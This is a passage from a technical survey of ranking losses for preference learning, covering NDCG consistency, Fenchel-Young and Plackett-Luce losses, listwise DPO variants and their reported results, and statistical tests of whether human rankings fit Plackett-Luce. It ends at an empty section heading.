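The softmax probability is therefore never larger than $1/r_i$. Substituting this into the DCG and using the concavity of the logarithm gives, for one list,

$$\text{NDCG}\;\ge\;e^{-L}-\frac{1}{\text{DCG of the best order}}$$

The guarantee can be very weak. For ratings of 5, 4 and 2 with $\gamma_i=0$, the lowest possible loss is 0.86, which guarantees an NDCG of only 0.40, while even the reversed list has an NDCG of 0.67. Bruch acknowledges that a bound alone is not enough, since a constant function can also bound the metric. The stronger argument for the loss is its results on benchmark search data, which were better and more robust than those of existing methods.

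### When a convex loss finds the best order

A surrogate is consistent for a metric if minimising it, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, also gives the best possible expected value of the metric. Duchi and colleagues show that a surrogate is consistent for NDCG if and only if minimising it always puts the scores in the same order as the responses' normalised gains, averaged over annotators. For each annotator, a response's normalised gain is its gain divided by the DCG of the best order for that annotator's ratings. Sorting by the averages gives the highest expected NDCG because the largest averages then have the smallest discounts.

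The order with the highest expected NDCG can differ from the order most annotators prefer. Suppose 40% of annotators rate A at 1 and B at 0, and 60% rate A at 4 and B at 5. Most annotators prefer B, B has the higher average rating, and ListNet gives B a probability of 0.546. But the average normalised gains are 0.622 for A and 0.460 for B, and expected NDCG is 0.912 with A first and 0.852 with B first. Bruch's loss puts B first with $\gamma_i=0$ and A first with $\gamma_i=1$. He claims consistency only where each query has a single set of graded labels or each user clicks on one item. The first case leaves out disagreement between annotators.

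A convex loss that is consistent for NDCG does exist. With $g_i$ for the normalised gain of response $i$, one version is

$$L=\sum_i g_i\sum_{j\ne i}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

For each pair, the expected loss is lowest when the ratio of the worths equals the ratio of the average gains. All pairs can satisfy this at once, so the worths become proportional to the average gains. In the example, a softmax of these scores gives A a probability of 0.575, which is A's share of the gains, even though only 40% of annotators rate A higher.

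The picture is worse if the metric counts disagreements with people's pairwise preferences. Duchi and colleagues show that finding the order with the fewest expected disagreements is NP-hard, so no efficiently minimisable loss can be consistent unless P = NP. Computing time is not the real obstacle for a set of nine responses, where a program could check all 362,880 orders. But common losses also fail where the best order is obvious. Consider these comparisons:

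| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 | 4 |
| B against C | 11 | 1 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |

A beats both B and C, and B beats C. A's surplus of wins over C, 20, is larger than the surpluses of A over B and B over C combined, which Duchi and colleagues call a low-noise setting. Yet the Bradley-Terry loss gives scores of 0.50 for A, 1.00 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because most of A's comparisons are with C, which it beats only narrowly. Duchi and colleagues prove that every loss that sums a convex function of the score differences, weighted by the observed preferences, gives the wrong order for some low-noise data. This happens only when some pairs are compared more often than others. If annotators rank the whole set, each pair occurs equally often and the pair-splitting loss orders responses by total wins, which is the correct order in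 a low-noise setting.

Their remedy is to combine many people's judgements of a query into one set of scores before applying the loss. This requires several judgements per prompt, which many preference datasets lack.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, ask how many numbers a model must learn for some convex loss to be consistent. They also consider mean average precision, a metric for yes-or-no relevance labels. For each relevant item, it takes the share of items ranked at or above that position that are relevant, then averages these shares.

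| Goal | Numbers needed for K responses | For nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best NDCG | at most $K$ | at most 9 |
| Fewest pairwise disagreements | $K(K-1)/2-2$ to $K(K-1)/2$ | 34 to 36 |
| Best mean average precision | $K(K-1)/2-4$ to $K(K+1)/2$ | 32 to 45 |
| All ranking probabilities | $K!-1$ | 362,879 |

A reward model gives each of K responses a single score. With five or more responses, no convex loss on K scores can lead to the order with the fewest disagreements for every distribution of preferences, including cyclic ones. This holds even if the developer uses a rule other than sorting to turn the scores into an order. K scores are enough under Plackett-Luce, because the response with the higher worth wins each pair more often, so sorting by the true scores is optimal.

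Ramaswamy and Agarwal also prove that estimating the probabilities of all possible labels is sufficient for any metric, since the developer can then calculate each order's expected value under that metric. Finding the best order for one metric takes much less information, but that order may be wrong for another metric. In the two-response example, a developer who trained for NDCG would have the right order for NDCG but could not tell from the scores that most annotators prefer B.

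### Fenchel-Young losses over rankings

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, construct a loss from a rule for turning scores into predictions. To apply it to rankings, give each response one point for every response ranked below it, so that ABC becomes the vector $y=(2,1,0)$. The six such vectors for three responses are the corners of a hexagon, and their weighted averages fill it. For K responses the shape is called a permutahedron. The prediction is the point $\mu$ in it that maximises

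$$\sum_i s_i\mu_i-\Omega(\mu)$$

where $\Omega$ is a convex function that moves the prediction away from the corners. If $\Omega$ is zero, the prediction is simply the sorted order. Write $\hat y(s)$ for the prediction and $\Omega^*(s)$ for the maximum value. The loss is

$$L(s;y)=\Omega^*(s)+\Omega(y)-\sum_i s_iy_i$$

The loss is convex and never negative. When $\Omega$ is strictly convex, the gradient of the loss is $\hat y(s)-y$, the predicted points minus the observed points. Points are K minus the rank, so the gradient also equals the observed ranks minus the predicted ranks.

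The scores and the observed ranking appear together only in the last term, which is linear in $y$. Apart from a constant, the expected loss therefore depends on the annotators' rankings only through their mean points, and it is lowest when the predicted points match those means. These losses recover only the mean ranks from the ranking distribution. If a third of annotators rank ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, all the mean ranks are 2 and the three scores are equal, although two thirds of annotators rank A above B.

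ListNet belongs to the same family. If the top choice gets one point and the rest get none, and $\Omega$ is the negative entropy, then the prediction is the softmax and the loss is ListNet's cross-entropy minus a term that does not depend on the model's scores.

The choice of $\Omega$ determines how to read the scores. With $\Omega=0$, equal scores always have zero loss, so the loss cannot guarantee an order. Blondel and colleagues also consider setting $\Omega$ to half the sum of squares, in which case computing the prediction takes little more time than a sort. If the mean points lie inside the permutahedron, the best scores are then the mean points, up to a common constant. For the worked example with worths 6, 3 and 1, they are 1.52, 1.08 and 0.39. These scores are correct for this loss but are not the logarithms of worths, so a developer who put them into the softmax would get top-choice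 probabilities of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Gumbel noise gives scores that are. Let $X_i$ be the perceived value of response $i$, its score plus standard Gumbel noise, and define $\Omega^*(s)$ as the average of the best achievable sum:

$$\Omega^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y\sum_i X_iy_i\Big]$$

Sorting by $X_i$ achieves the maximum, and each response's points are then the number of responses it beats. Each pair therefore contributes the larger of its two values to the sum. The larger of two Gumbel variables centred on $s_i$ and $s_j$ has a mean of $\log(w_i+w_j)$ plus Euler's constant, about 0.577, so

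$$\Omega^*(s)=\sum_{i<j}\log(w_i+w_j)+0.577\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Subtracting $\sum_i s_iy_i$ removes the winner's score once for each pair. Each pair then contributes the Bradley-Terry loss, $\log(w_i+w_j)-s_{\text{winner}}$, plus the constant. For a complete ranking, $\Omega(y)$ equals minus the same constant, so the Fenchel-Young loss with Gumbel noise is exactly the pair-splitting loss.

For worths 6, 3 and 1, the logarithms sum to $\log 9+\log 7+\log 4=5.53$. For the ranking ABC, $\sum_i s_iy_i=2(1.79)+1.10=4.68$. The difference is 0.85, which equals the pair-splitting loss found earlier, and the gradients also match.

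### What each loss recovers

The table assumes unlimited data, a fixed response set and a model that can give each response any score.

| Loss | Label | What it recovers | Choice probabilities from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-ranking (ListMLE) | Complete ranking | The closest Plackett-Luce distribution | All, if annotators follow Plackett-Luce |
| Top-choice, or ListNet on choice shares | Best response | Top-choice probabilities | Top-choice always; all under Plackett-Luce |
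| Pair-splitting, or Fenchel-Young with Gumbel noise | Complete ranking | Mean ranks | Pairwise if they fit Bradley-Terry; all under Plackett-Luce |
| Fenchel-Young with squares | Complete ranking | Mean ranks | None by the softmax formula |
| ListNet on ratings | Ratings | Average softmax of the ratings | None, unless a rating point has the right value in log-odds |
| Regression-compatible, without division by $C$ | Yes or no for each response | Probability of a yes | None |
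| Cross-entropy with NDCG gains | Ratings | Average share of the gains | None; best NDCG order in special cases |
| Pairs weighted by normalised gain | Ratings | Ratios of average normalised gains | None; best NDCG order always |

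## Applying ranking losses directly to a language model

The losses described so far train a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead computes each response's score from the language model's own probabilities. Any ranking loss can use these scores, so a developer can train the language model directly on rankings. Researchers call this approach listwise preference optimization. Most methods still reduce partial rankings and single-best choices to pairs, according to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025).

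### The implicit score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the same language model before preference training. Write $M(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $M_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{ref}})$$

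where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Define

$$M^*(y\mid x)=\frac{M_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y M_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M^*)$, which is highest when $M=M^*$. The constant $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, is the source of the hard-to-compute term mentioned earlier. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

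$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{M^*(y\mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The implicit score is the first term, with the model in training in place of $M^*$:

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{M(y_i\mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, put this expression into the Plackett-Luce formula. At each stage $k$, the worth of every remaining response contains the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$, which therefore cancels:

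$$\frac{Z(x)^\beta e^{s_{\pi_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}Z(x)^\beta e^{s_{\pi_j}}}=\frac{e^{s_{\pi_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{\pi_j}}}$$

Using implicit scores in the full-ranking loss gives Plackett-Luce DPO. With two responses there is only one stage, and the loss when the first response wins is $\log(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$, which is ordinary DPO. Keeping only the first stage of a longer ranking gives the top-choice loss that Hong and colleagues use. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) mentions a method, RCPO, that extends the idea to other ranking models.

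To compute the scores, a developer runs both models on all K responses, adds up each model's log-probabilities for the tokens in each response, subtracts the reference model's total from the other model's, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$. The reference model doesn't change, so the developer needs to compute its totals only once.

### What the minimiser recovers

$M^*$ exists for any set of rewards, so implicit scores can express any pattern of score differences. The earlier result for reward models therefore also applies here. The full-ranking loss is lowest when the differences between implicit scores equal the true differences, provided that annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the network can represent the solution, and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. At that minimum, the softmax of the implicit scores gives the correct choice probabilities.

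The worth of a response is $(M/M_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, so a developer must use the same $\beta$ to read the scores as to train the model. If responses A and B have worths 6 and 3, training at $\beta=0.1$ has to raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. At $\beta=0.05$, the factor is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Both models imply that A beats B two thirds of the time when each is read with its own $\beta$. A developer who reads the first model with $\beta=0.2$ doubles the scores and gets a probability of 0.8 instead.

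The language model's raw probabilities are not choice probabilities. Suppose the reference model is 4,096 times as likely to write B as A. After perfect training at $\beta=0.1$, the model is still four times as likely to write B as A, although its implicit scores correctly favour A by 2 to 1. The model would fail a common test of ranking accuracy, which checks only whether the preferred response has the higher raw probability.

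The loss also doesn't determine the total probability that the model assigns to the response set. Halving the probability of each of the K ranked responses subtracts the same constant from every score, which doesn't change the loss. The removed probability goes to unranked responses, which may be better or worse than the ranked ones.

Wu and colleagues prove that the loss is convex if the response sets are fixed in advance and the model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to the normalising constant. The loss may not be convex if the model generates the responses during training, because each update then also changes the data.

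### Changes that alter the meaning of the scores

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) object in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* that a preferred response can have a high implicit score and still be unlikely. Their method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), drops the reference model and starts from the average log-probability per token, $\log M(y\mid x)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length. Dividing by length reduces the bias towards short responses.

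With the full-ranking loss, a softmax of length-normalised scores can in principle recover choice probabilities. But the trained model no longer solves the penalised reward problem, so its log-ratio to the reference model can't be interpreted as a reward. Length normalisation also makes strong preferences hard to represent. For odds of 6 to 1 between A and C, the typical token in A must be six times as probable as the typical token in C. Two fluent responses seldom differ that much, so the model must either make C implausible as text or understate the preference. Multiplying the averages by a constant greater than 1 eases this problem.

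Margins distort the recovered choice probabilities. A method with margin $\gamma$ trains on $\log(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l-\gamma)})$, where $w$ is the preferred response and $l$ the other. If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B and $\gamma=1$, the expected loss is lowest when the scores imply a 0.77 probability of choosing A, instead of 0.67. DRPO uses margins that grow with the distance between two responses' ranks. These margins are defined only for ranked responses, so the scores that the loss compares during training differ from those the model gives to new responses.

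Weights can have a similar effect. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

$$\Delta_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

Here $G_i$ and $D_i$ are the gain and discount from NDCG, the ranking metric in the previous section, computed from a quality label between 0 and 1 and the response's place in the model's current order. They call the method LiPO-λ. The second factor is harmless for the probabilities, since it is the same whichever response the annotator prefers. The first counts a win by a wide margin for more than a narrow one. If each label is the share of comparisons that a response wins in one annotator's ranking, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, the worked example gives these odds:

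| Pair | True odds | Odds after weighting by gain |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| B over C | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A over C | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Objectives based on NDCG itself do not use the choice probabilities. In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) keep the implicit score but maximise a smooth version of NDCG. Their method, PPA, replaces the sorted order with a matrix of weights for how much of each place each response occupies. A temperature $\tau$ controls how closely this matrix approximates a real sort. They show that, at the optimum, the model orders the responses as the labels do.

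The case of two responses shows what happens to the probabilities. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)/\tau})$ be the weight of the first response in first place. Before normalisation, the smoothed gain is

$$pG_1+(1-p)G_2+0.63\,[(1-p)G_1+pG_2]=\text{constant}+0.37\,(G_1-G_2)\,p$$

This is linear in $p$. If 60% of annotators rate A above B and 40% rate B above A by the same amount, the average keeps rising as $p$ approaches 1. PPA therefore rewards overconfidence, like the improper loss $1-p(y)$ from the first section. For two responses, DRPO's smoothed NDCG also has its optimum at the extreme.

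| Method | Loss | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce DPO | Full-ranking | All choice probabilities, if annotators follow Plackett-Luce |
| DPO on all pairs | Pair-splitting | The same |
| LiPO-λ | Pairs weighted by gain and place | An order, with distorted odds |
| PPA | Smoothed NDCG | An order |
| DRPO | Smoothed NDCG on length-normalised scores with margins | An order |

Zhao and colleagues defend the NDCG objective with an example in which two responses are in the wrong order, yet the average DPO loss over three pairs is 0.662, lower than the 0.693 that equal scores would give. The example is correct, but it concerns a model partway through training. When the labels always give the same order, the DPO loss keeps falling as the scores spread out in that order. Their proof that NDCG training corrects more wrongly ordered pairs is also weak, because it assumes that NDCG training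 is more likely to change the scores in the right direction.

### Who ranked the responses

| Experiment | Responses per prompt | Source of the rankings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, main tests | 8 | Reward model | T5, 770 million and 11 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenAssistant | 3 | People | T5, 770 million |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Reward model | Qwen2-0.5B, Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B |
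| Zhou and colleagues, dialogue | 8 | Reward model | Qwen1.5-0.5B and 1.8B |
| Zhou and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 4 | AI judge | Mistral-7B |
| Wu and colleagues, fixed responses | 4 | AI judge | Qwen3-0.6B and 8B |

People ranked the training responses in only one of these experiments. A reward model that gives each response a fixed score always ranks the same set of responses in the same order, so the language model can't learn choice probabilities from disagreement between rankings. As with a single ranking per prompt, the full-ranking loss then keeps falling as the gaps between the language model's scores grow, and $\beta$ doesn't stop this.

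Liu and colleagues' reward model estimated a win probability for every pair of responses, and they averaged each response's probabilities into one label. The full-ranking and pair-splitting losses used only the order of these labels, so labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 had the same effect as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. To keep the pairwise probabilities, a developer can use them as targets, weighting the Bradley-Terry loss for each outcome of a pair by that outcome's estimated probability.

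### Different losses on the same rankings

The cleanest comparisons give every loss the same response sets and labels. The table shows win rates in percent from three such experiments.

| Loss | Liu, summaries | Liu, dialogue | Zhao, Qwen2-0.5B | Zhao, Mistral-7B | Zhou, Qwen1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 58.7 | 78.3 | 33.9 |
| Full ranking | 67.1 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 35.7 |
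| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 58.8 | 80.7 | 35.6 |
| Smoothed NDCG | – | – | 60.2 | 80.9 | 38.3 |

The columns are not comparable because each paper used a different evaluation. Liu and colleagues had the language model PaLM 2 compare the trained model's output with a target text from the dataset. Zhao and colleagues averaged four evaluations that compared the trained model with the model before preference training. Their Mistral results come from an earlier version of the work, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024). Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each output with the dataset's preferred response.

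The full-ranking loss does not consistently beat the pairwise loss. LiPO-λ clearly beats both on dialogue, where Liu and colleagues' 95% intervals are about ±1 point, but on summaries the intervals overlap. Smoothed NDCG scores highest in all three columns where it appears, though it beats LiPO-λ by only 0.14 points on Mistral-7B. A different smooth approximation of NDCG averaged 77.5 on Mistral-7B, below all four losses in the table.

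Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to decline as PPA's objective more closely approximated NDCG. They also suggest that forcing a strict order on several good responses makes some of them less likely.

Liu and colleagues also tested the version of ListNet that divides each label by the sum of the labels. Its win rate was only 58.6% on summaries and 28.9% on dialogue. They attribute this to many responses having high labels at once, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. With eight responses, the average win rates sum to 4, so even a response that wins every comparison, with a label of 0.94, gets a target of only 0.23.

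In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2-0.5B, a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-(s_w-s_l))$, had the second-best average, 59.7. For a single pair, the score gap that minimizes this loss is 1 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the first response. A loss can therefore produce a competitive language model even if the score gap doesn't reflect how strongly annotators agree.

### Extra responses and other changes

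Comparisons with ordinary DPO often change the data along with the loss. On Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues' DPO baseline with one pair per prompt averaged 67.4. Using all the pairs from eight responses raised this to 78.3, and switching to PPA added another 2.6 points. About four fifths of the total gain came without changing the form of the loss. The single pair was always the best response against the worst, so the choice of pairs may have mattered as well as their number.

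In DRPO, Zhou and colleagues change both the loss and the score. With both changes, DRPO had a win rate of 42.8% on Qwen1.5-0.5B, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ. With the ordinary implicit score, DRPO's win rate fell to 38.3%. The reported uncertainties are three to four points on each side, so this smaller lead over LiPO-λ is not convincing. The new score had a much larger effect on PiRank, another differentiable ranking method, raising its win rate from 26.1% to 42.4%. Trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four AI-graded responses per prompt, DRPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for ordinary DPO.

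Wu and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce DPO, trained on full rankings, with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. They measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The larger model scored higher with Plackett-Luce DPO than with ordinary DPO (0.362 vs. 0.316), but the smaller one scored slightly lower (0.288 vs. 0.298). Ordinary DPO used only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so the larger model's gain could come from the additional responses rather than from the loss.

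Wu and colleagues also let the model generate its own responses during training, with a reward model to rank them. Increasing the number of responses from two to four did not reliably help. With GPT-4 as judge, the smaller model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell from 7.8% to 5.9%, and the larger model's fell from 25.0% to 23.8%. They suggest that the reward model makes more mistakes when it ranks more responses. Their robust version of the loss relaxes the Plackett-Luce model.

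### Evidence from people

Liu and colleagues tested the losses on human rankings from OpenAssistant, using 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for validation. The win rates were 27.1% for LiPO-λ, 25.5% for the all-pairs loss and 23.5% for the full-ranking loss. The best and worst differ by five or six prompts, which is too few to rank the losses.

Human raters also judged outputs from models trained on reward-model rankings. When they picked the best of three summaries, they chose the one from LiPO-λ 40% of the time, the all-pairs loss 19% and the full-ranking loss 16%, with no clear winner in the remaining cases. For dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. Zhao and colleagues' raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LiPO-λ in 54%. They judged 300 pairs across three match-ups, or about 100 pairs in each. That gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so neither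 result is distinguishable from an even split.

### Calibration

The main results of these experiments are win rates and measures of order, neither of which shows whether the choice probabilities from the implicit scores match how often people choose each response. Win rates depend on the text the model generates, and Kendall's tau measures only order. The calibration results from Thies and colleagues concern reward models, whose scores do not depend on a reference model or on $\beta$. To test the choice probabilities of a model trained with Plackett-Luce DPO, a developer needs human rankings of new response sets and must compute the implicit scores with the original reference model and the training value of $\beta$.

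## Checking whether human rankings fit Plackett-Luce

Plackett-Luce makes four assumptions about how annotators rank responses. A developer can check each one, but violations of different assumptions often look alike.

| Assumption | What must hold | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The odds between two responses are the same in every response set | Show some annotators the whole set and others a subset |
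| Equal noise at every stage | Annotators pick the third-best response as reliably as the best | Fit each stage separately and compare the scores |
| Ranking from best to worst | At each stage the annotator picks the best remaining response | Fit the rankings in reverse as well |
| Shared worths | A response has the same worth for every annotator | Fit groups of annotators separately |

If many annotators have ranked the same three or four responses, one test covers all four assumptions. The developer fits Plackett-Luce and uses a chi-squared test to compare the expected count of each ranking with the actual count. Mollica and Tardella (2022), in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling*, trace this approach for fewer than five items to Cohen and Mallows. The test has 3 degrees of freedom for three responses and 20 for four, one for each equation that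 Plackett-Luce imposes. In the worked example with worths 6, 3 and 1, the rarest ranking has probability 0.033, so the developer needs 150 rankings for its expected count to reach five, a common minimum for this test. Preference datasets seldom have that many rankings of the same responses, and a poor fit does not show which assumption failed.

### Effects of the other responses in the set

Critics have disputed IIA since Debreu reviewed Luce's 1959 book. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, describe three well-known violations:

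- **Attraction:** an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. A clear explanation may look better beside a clumsy version of itself.
- **Compromise:** people favour the middle option. A response of medium length may gain when the others are very short and very long.
- **Similarity:** similar options divide their supporters between them.

The similarity effect is a particular risk for response sets because several samples from one language model can be near-copies. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with odds of 2:1, and the developer adds a near-copy of A. Under IIA, A and its copy would each come first 40% of the time and B 20%. If annotators instead choose between the two kinds of response and then pick a copy at random, all three come first a third of the time, and the odds of A over B fall to 1:1.

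Tomlinson and Benson found statistically significant context effects in existing data on consumer choices. People who saw more discounted hotels were willing to pay more, and people who were offered more oily kinds of sushi showed a stronger dislike of oiliness. These are correlations, so something else about the people or the sets may explain them. They are also little help in predicting the size or direction of context effects in response sets. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that most experiments against IIA use only three items, and that the known effects often conflict. For example, resembling another option helps an option under the attraction effect but hurts it under the similarity effect.

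For a direct test on model responses, the developer would randomly assign annotators to see either A and B alone or all three responses, and compare the odds of A over B as the top choice between the two groups. With the worths from the worked example, detecting a fall in the odds from 2 to 1.5 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 900 choices from each group. Luce made a similar calculation in his book and arrived at thousands of choices.

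Deleting C from rankings of the whole set cannot replace comparing top choices. As an earlier section explained, any annotator who sorts independent noisy scores ranks A above B equally often with and without C, even if her choices violate IIA.

A cheaper test pools rankings from many prompts. Tomlinson and Benson let each feature's weight depend on the average features of the choice set. A developer could use this to test whether annotators reward length more or less when the other responses are long. If the weights on these averages are all zero, the model reduces to the ordinary softmax, so a standard likelihood-ratio test applies. The test can only detect context effects that depend on the chosen features.

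Economists have older general-purpose tests of IIA, including those of Hausman and McFadden and of Small and Hsiao, which compare estimates made with and without one of the options. Seshadri and Ugander review simulations in which these tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

Seshadri and Ugander also prove that any test that reliably detects every kind of violation needs a number of choices at least proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the sets in which a violation might occur. For nine responses and all 502 subsets of two or more, $d$ is 2,295. For twenty responses it is about 10.5 million, so the minimum number of choices is 68 times as high. If the developer cares only about pairs, going from nine responses to twenty multiplies the minimum by only 2.3. It is therefore better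 to test only the set sizes that annotators will see, and preferably to test for a specific suspected effect.

A larger reward model does not let Plackett-Luce fit rankings that violate IIA if the model still scores each response separately. In *Generalized Engression Models*, Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) simulated three-item rankings that violate IIA. Plackett-Luce could not match the probabilities of the six possible orders, even when its scores were flexible functions of the input.

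### Noise at later stages

Economists call Plackett-Luce the rank-ordered logit when the scores depend on measured features, and they use it to analyze surveys in which people rank products or policies. If the model holds, fitting it to first choices alone gives the same scores as fitting it to complete rankings, apart from sampling error. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) describes a series of studies, beginning with Chapman and Staelin (1982), in which the estimates changed significantly as the researchers included more ranks. Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed that the estimates often shrink steadily with each lower rank, as if people were less certain about the options they like less.

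The usual explanation is that ranking many options is tiring or confusing. In that case, the choice at stage $k$ follows a softmax with its own multiplier $\lambda_k$:

$$P(i \text{ chosen at stage } k)=\frac{e^{\lambda_k s_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ remaining}} e^{\lambda_k s_j}}$$

Plackett-Luce requires all the multipliers to be equal. If the multiplier in the worked example is 1 at the first stage and 0.5 at the second, then after A wins, B takes second place 63% of the time instead of 75%.

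Yan and Yoo show that the same symptom can appear even when annotators are equally careful throughout. In their example, people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The noise is uniform, with the same variance as Gumbel noise. The table gives the score gaps that a softmax model would learn from unlimited data. The second-choice column comes from fitting one set of scores to the second choices implied by Yan and Yoo's ranking probabilities.

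| Gap | True | First choices only | Second choices only | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Y minus Z | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| X minus Z | 2.22 | 2.21 | 1.47 | 1.85 |

Second choices look much less reliable than first choices, even though each person sorted the options once, with the same amount of noise on each option. Normal noise has a similar effect, and the gap between X and Z falls from 2.33 for first choices to 1.97 for complete rankings. Yoo (2012) argued in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data* that small departures from the assumed noise could explain the unstable estimates.

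The scores differ across stages in this example because the choices violate IIA. The odds of Y over Z are 3.6 to 1 for first place among three options but only 2.6 to 1 when people see Y and Z alone. Unequal scores across stages are therefore good evidence against Plackett-Luce but weak evidence that annotators get tired.

Having people compare the pair on its own can help distinguish the two explanations. With uniform noise and a single sort, Y beats Z in 72% of complete rankings and also in 72% of separate comparisons. With the tired annotators in the worked example, B beats C in 68% of complete rankings but 75% of separate comparisons. If the two rates agree but the stage-by-stage scores differ, the shape of the noise is the likely cause. If the rates differ, the length of the task or a context effect is more likely.

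*Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) later proposed an estimator that does not assume Gumbel noise. With $n$ rankings, its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many rankings, versus four times for an ordinary likelihood fit.

### Ranking from best to worst

An annotator may rank responses by discarding the worst one first. If at each stage she discards one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to some measure of its badness, her rankings follow a worst-first Luce process. This is a different model from Plackett-Luce, as the worked example shows.

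Under Plackett-Luce with worths 6, 3 and 1, C comes last with probability 0.707, B with 0.217 and A with 0.076. A worst-first process that matches these frequencies must have badness in the same proportions. Once it has put C last, it must choose B as the next worst with probability

$$\frac{0.217}{0.217+0.076}=0.740$$

But in the actual rankings, ABC has probability 0.450 and BAC has 0.257, so when C is last, B is second-last with probability 0.450/0.707 = 0.636. No badness values can match both figures.

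The two models can still be close. The worst-first process that best fits these rankings has an expected loss 0.033 higher than the true model's 1.42. It would take about 230 rankings of this response set for the expected difference in held-out loss to reach two standard errors.

Annotators may also fill in the places in a less regular order. For example, an annotator might pick the worst of four responses first, then the best, then the third and second. Mollica and Tardella's extended Plackett-Luce model allows any order. Four places can be filled in only 24 orders, so a developer can fit the model with each one and compare the held-out losses.

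Mollica and Tardella also propose a quicker diagnostic. Under the model, the order of the items by their probability of being chosen at the first stage must be the reverse of their order at the last stage. In ordinary Plackett-Luce, the response with the most first places must therefore have the fewest last places, and so on down the list. A violation is evidence against the model, but passing does not show that annotators ranked from best to worst, because a worst-first process has the same property. If annotators drag responses into place on a screen, the recorded sequence of their moves is more direct evidence of the direction, although they may decide on the ranking before they move anything.

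### Worths shared by all annotators

Even if every annotator follows Plackett-Luce, their pooled rankings may not if their tastes differ. Suppose half the annotators have worths 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half have worths 1, 3 and 6. Together they rank A first 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%. From these shares, Plackett-Luce predicts that when A is first, B comes second with probability 0.30/0.65, or 46%. The actual probability is 69%, because an annotator who ranks A first probably belongs to the first half, which prefers B to C.

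First choices from a fixed set don't reveal differences in annotators' tastes, since worths of 35, 30 and 35 reproduce those choices exactly. The differences appear at the second stage, where they could be mistaken for a change in the noise or a violation of IIA. To test for them directly, the developer needs to know which annotator produced each ranking. One method is to fit separate scores for groups of annotators, such as speakers of different languages, and check whether the held-out loss falls. Grouping annotators by how they ranked responses to other prompts can detect differences that demographic categories miss.

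### Held-out comparisons with richer models

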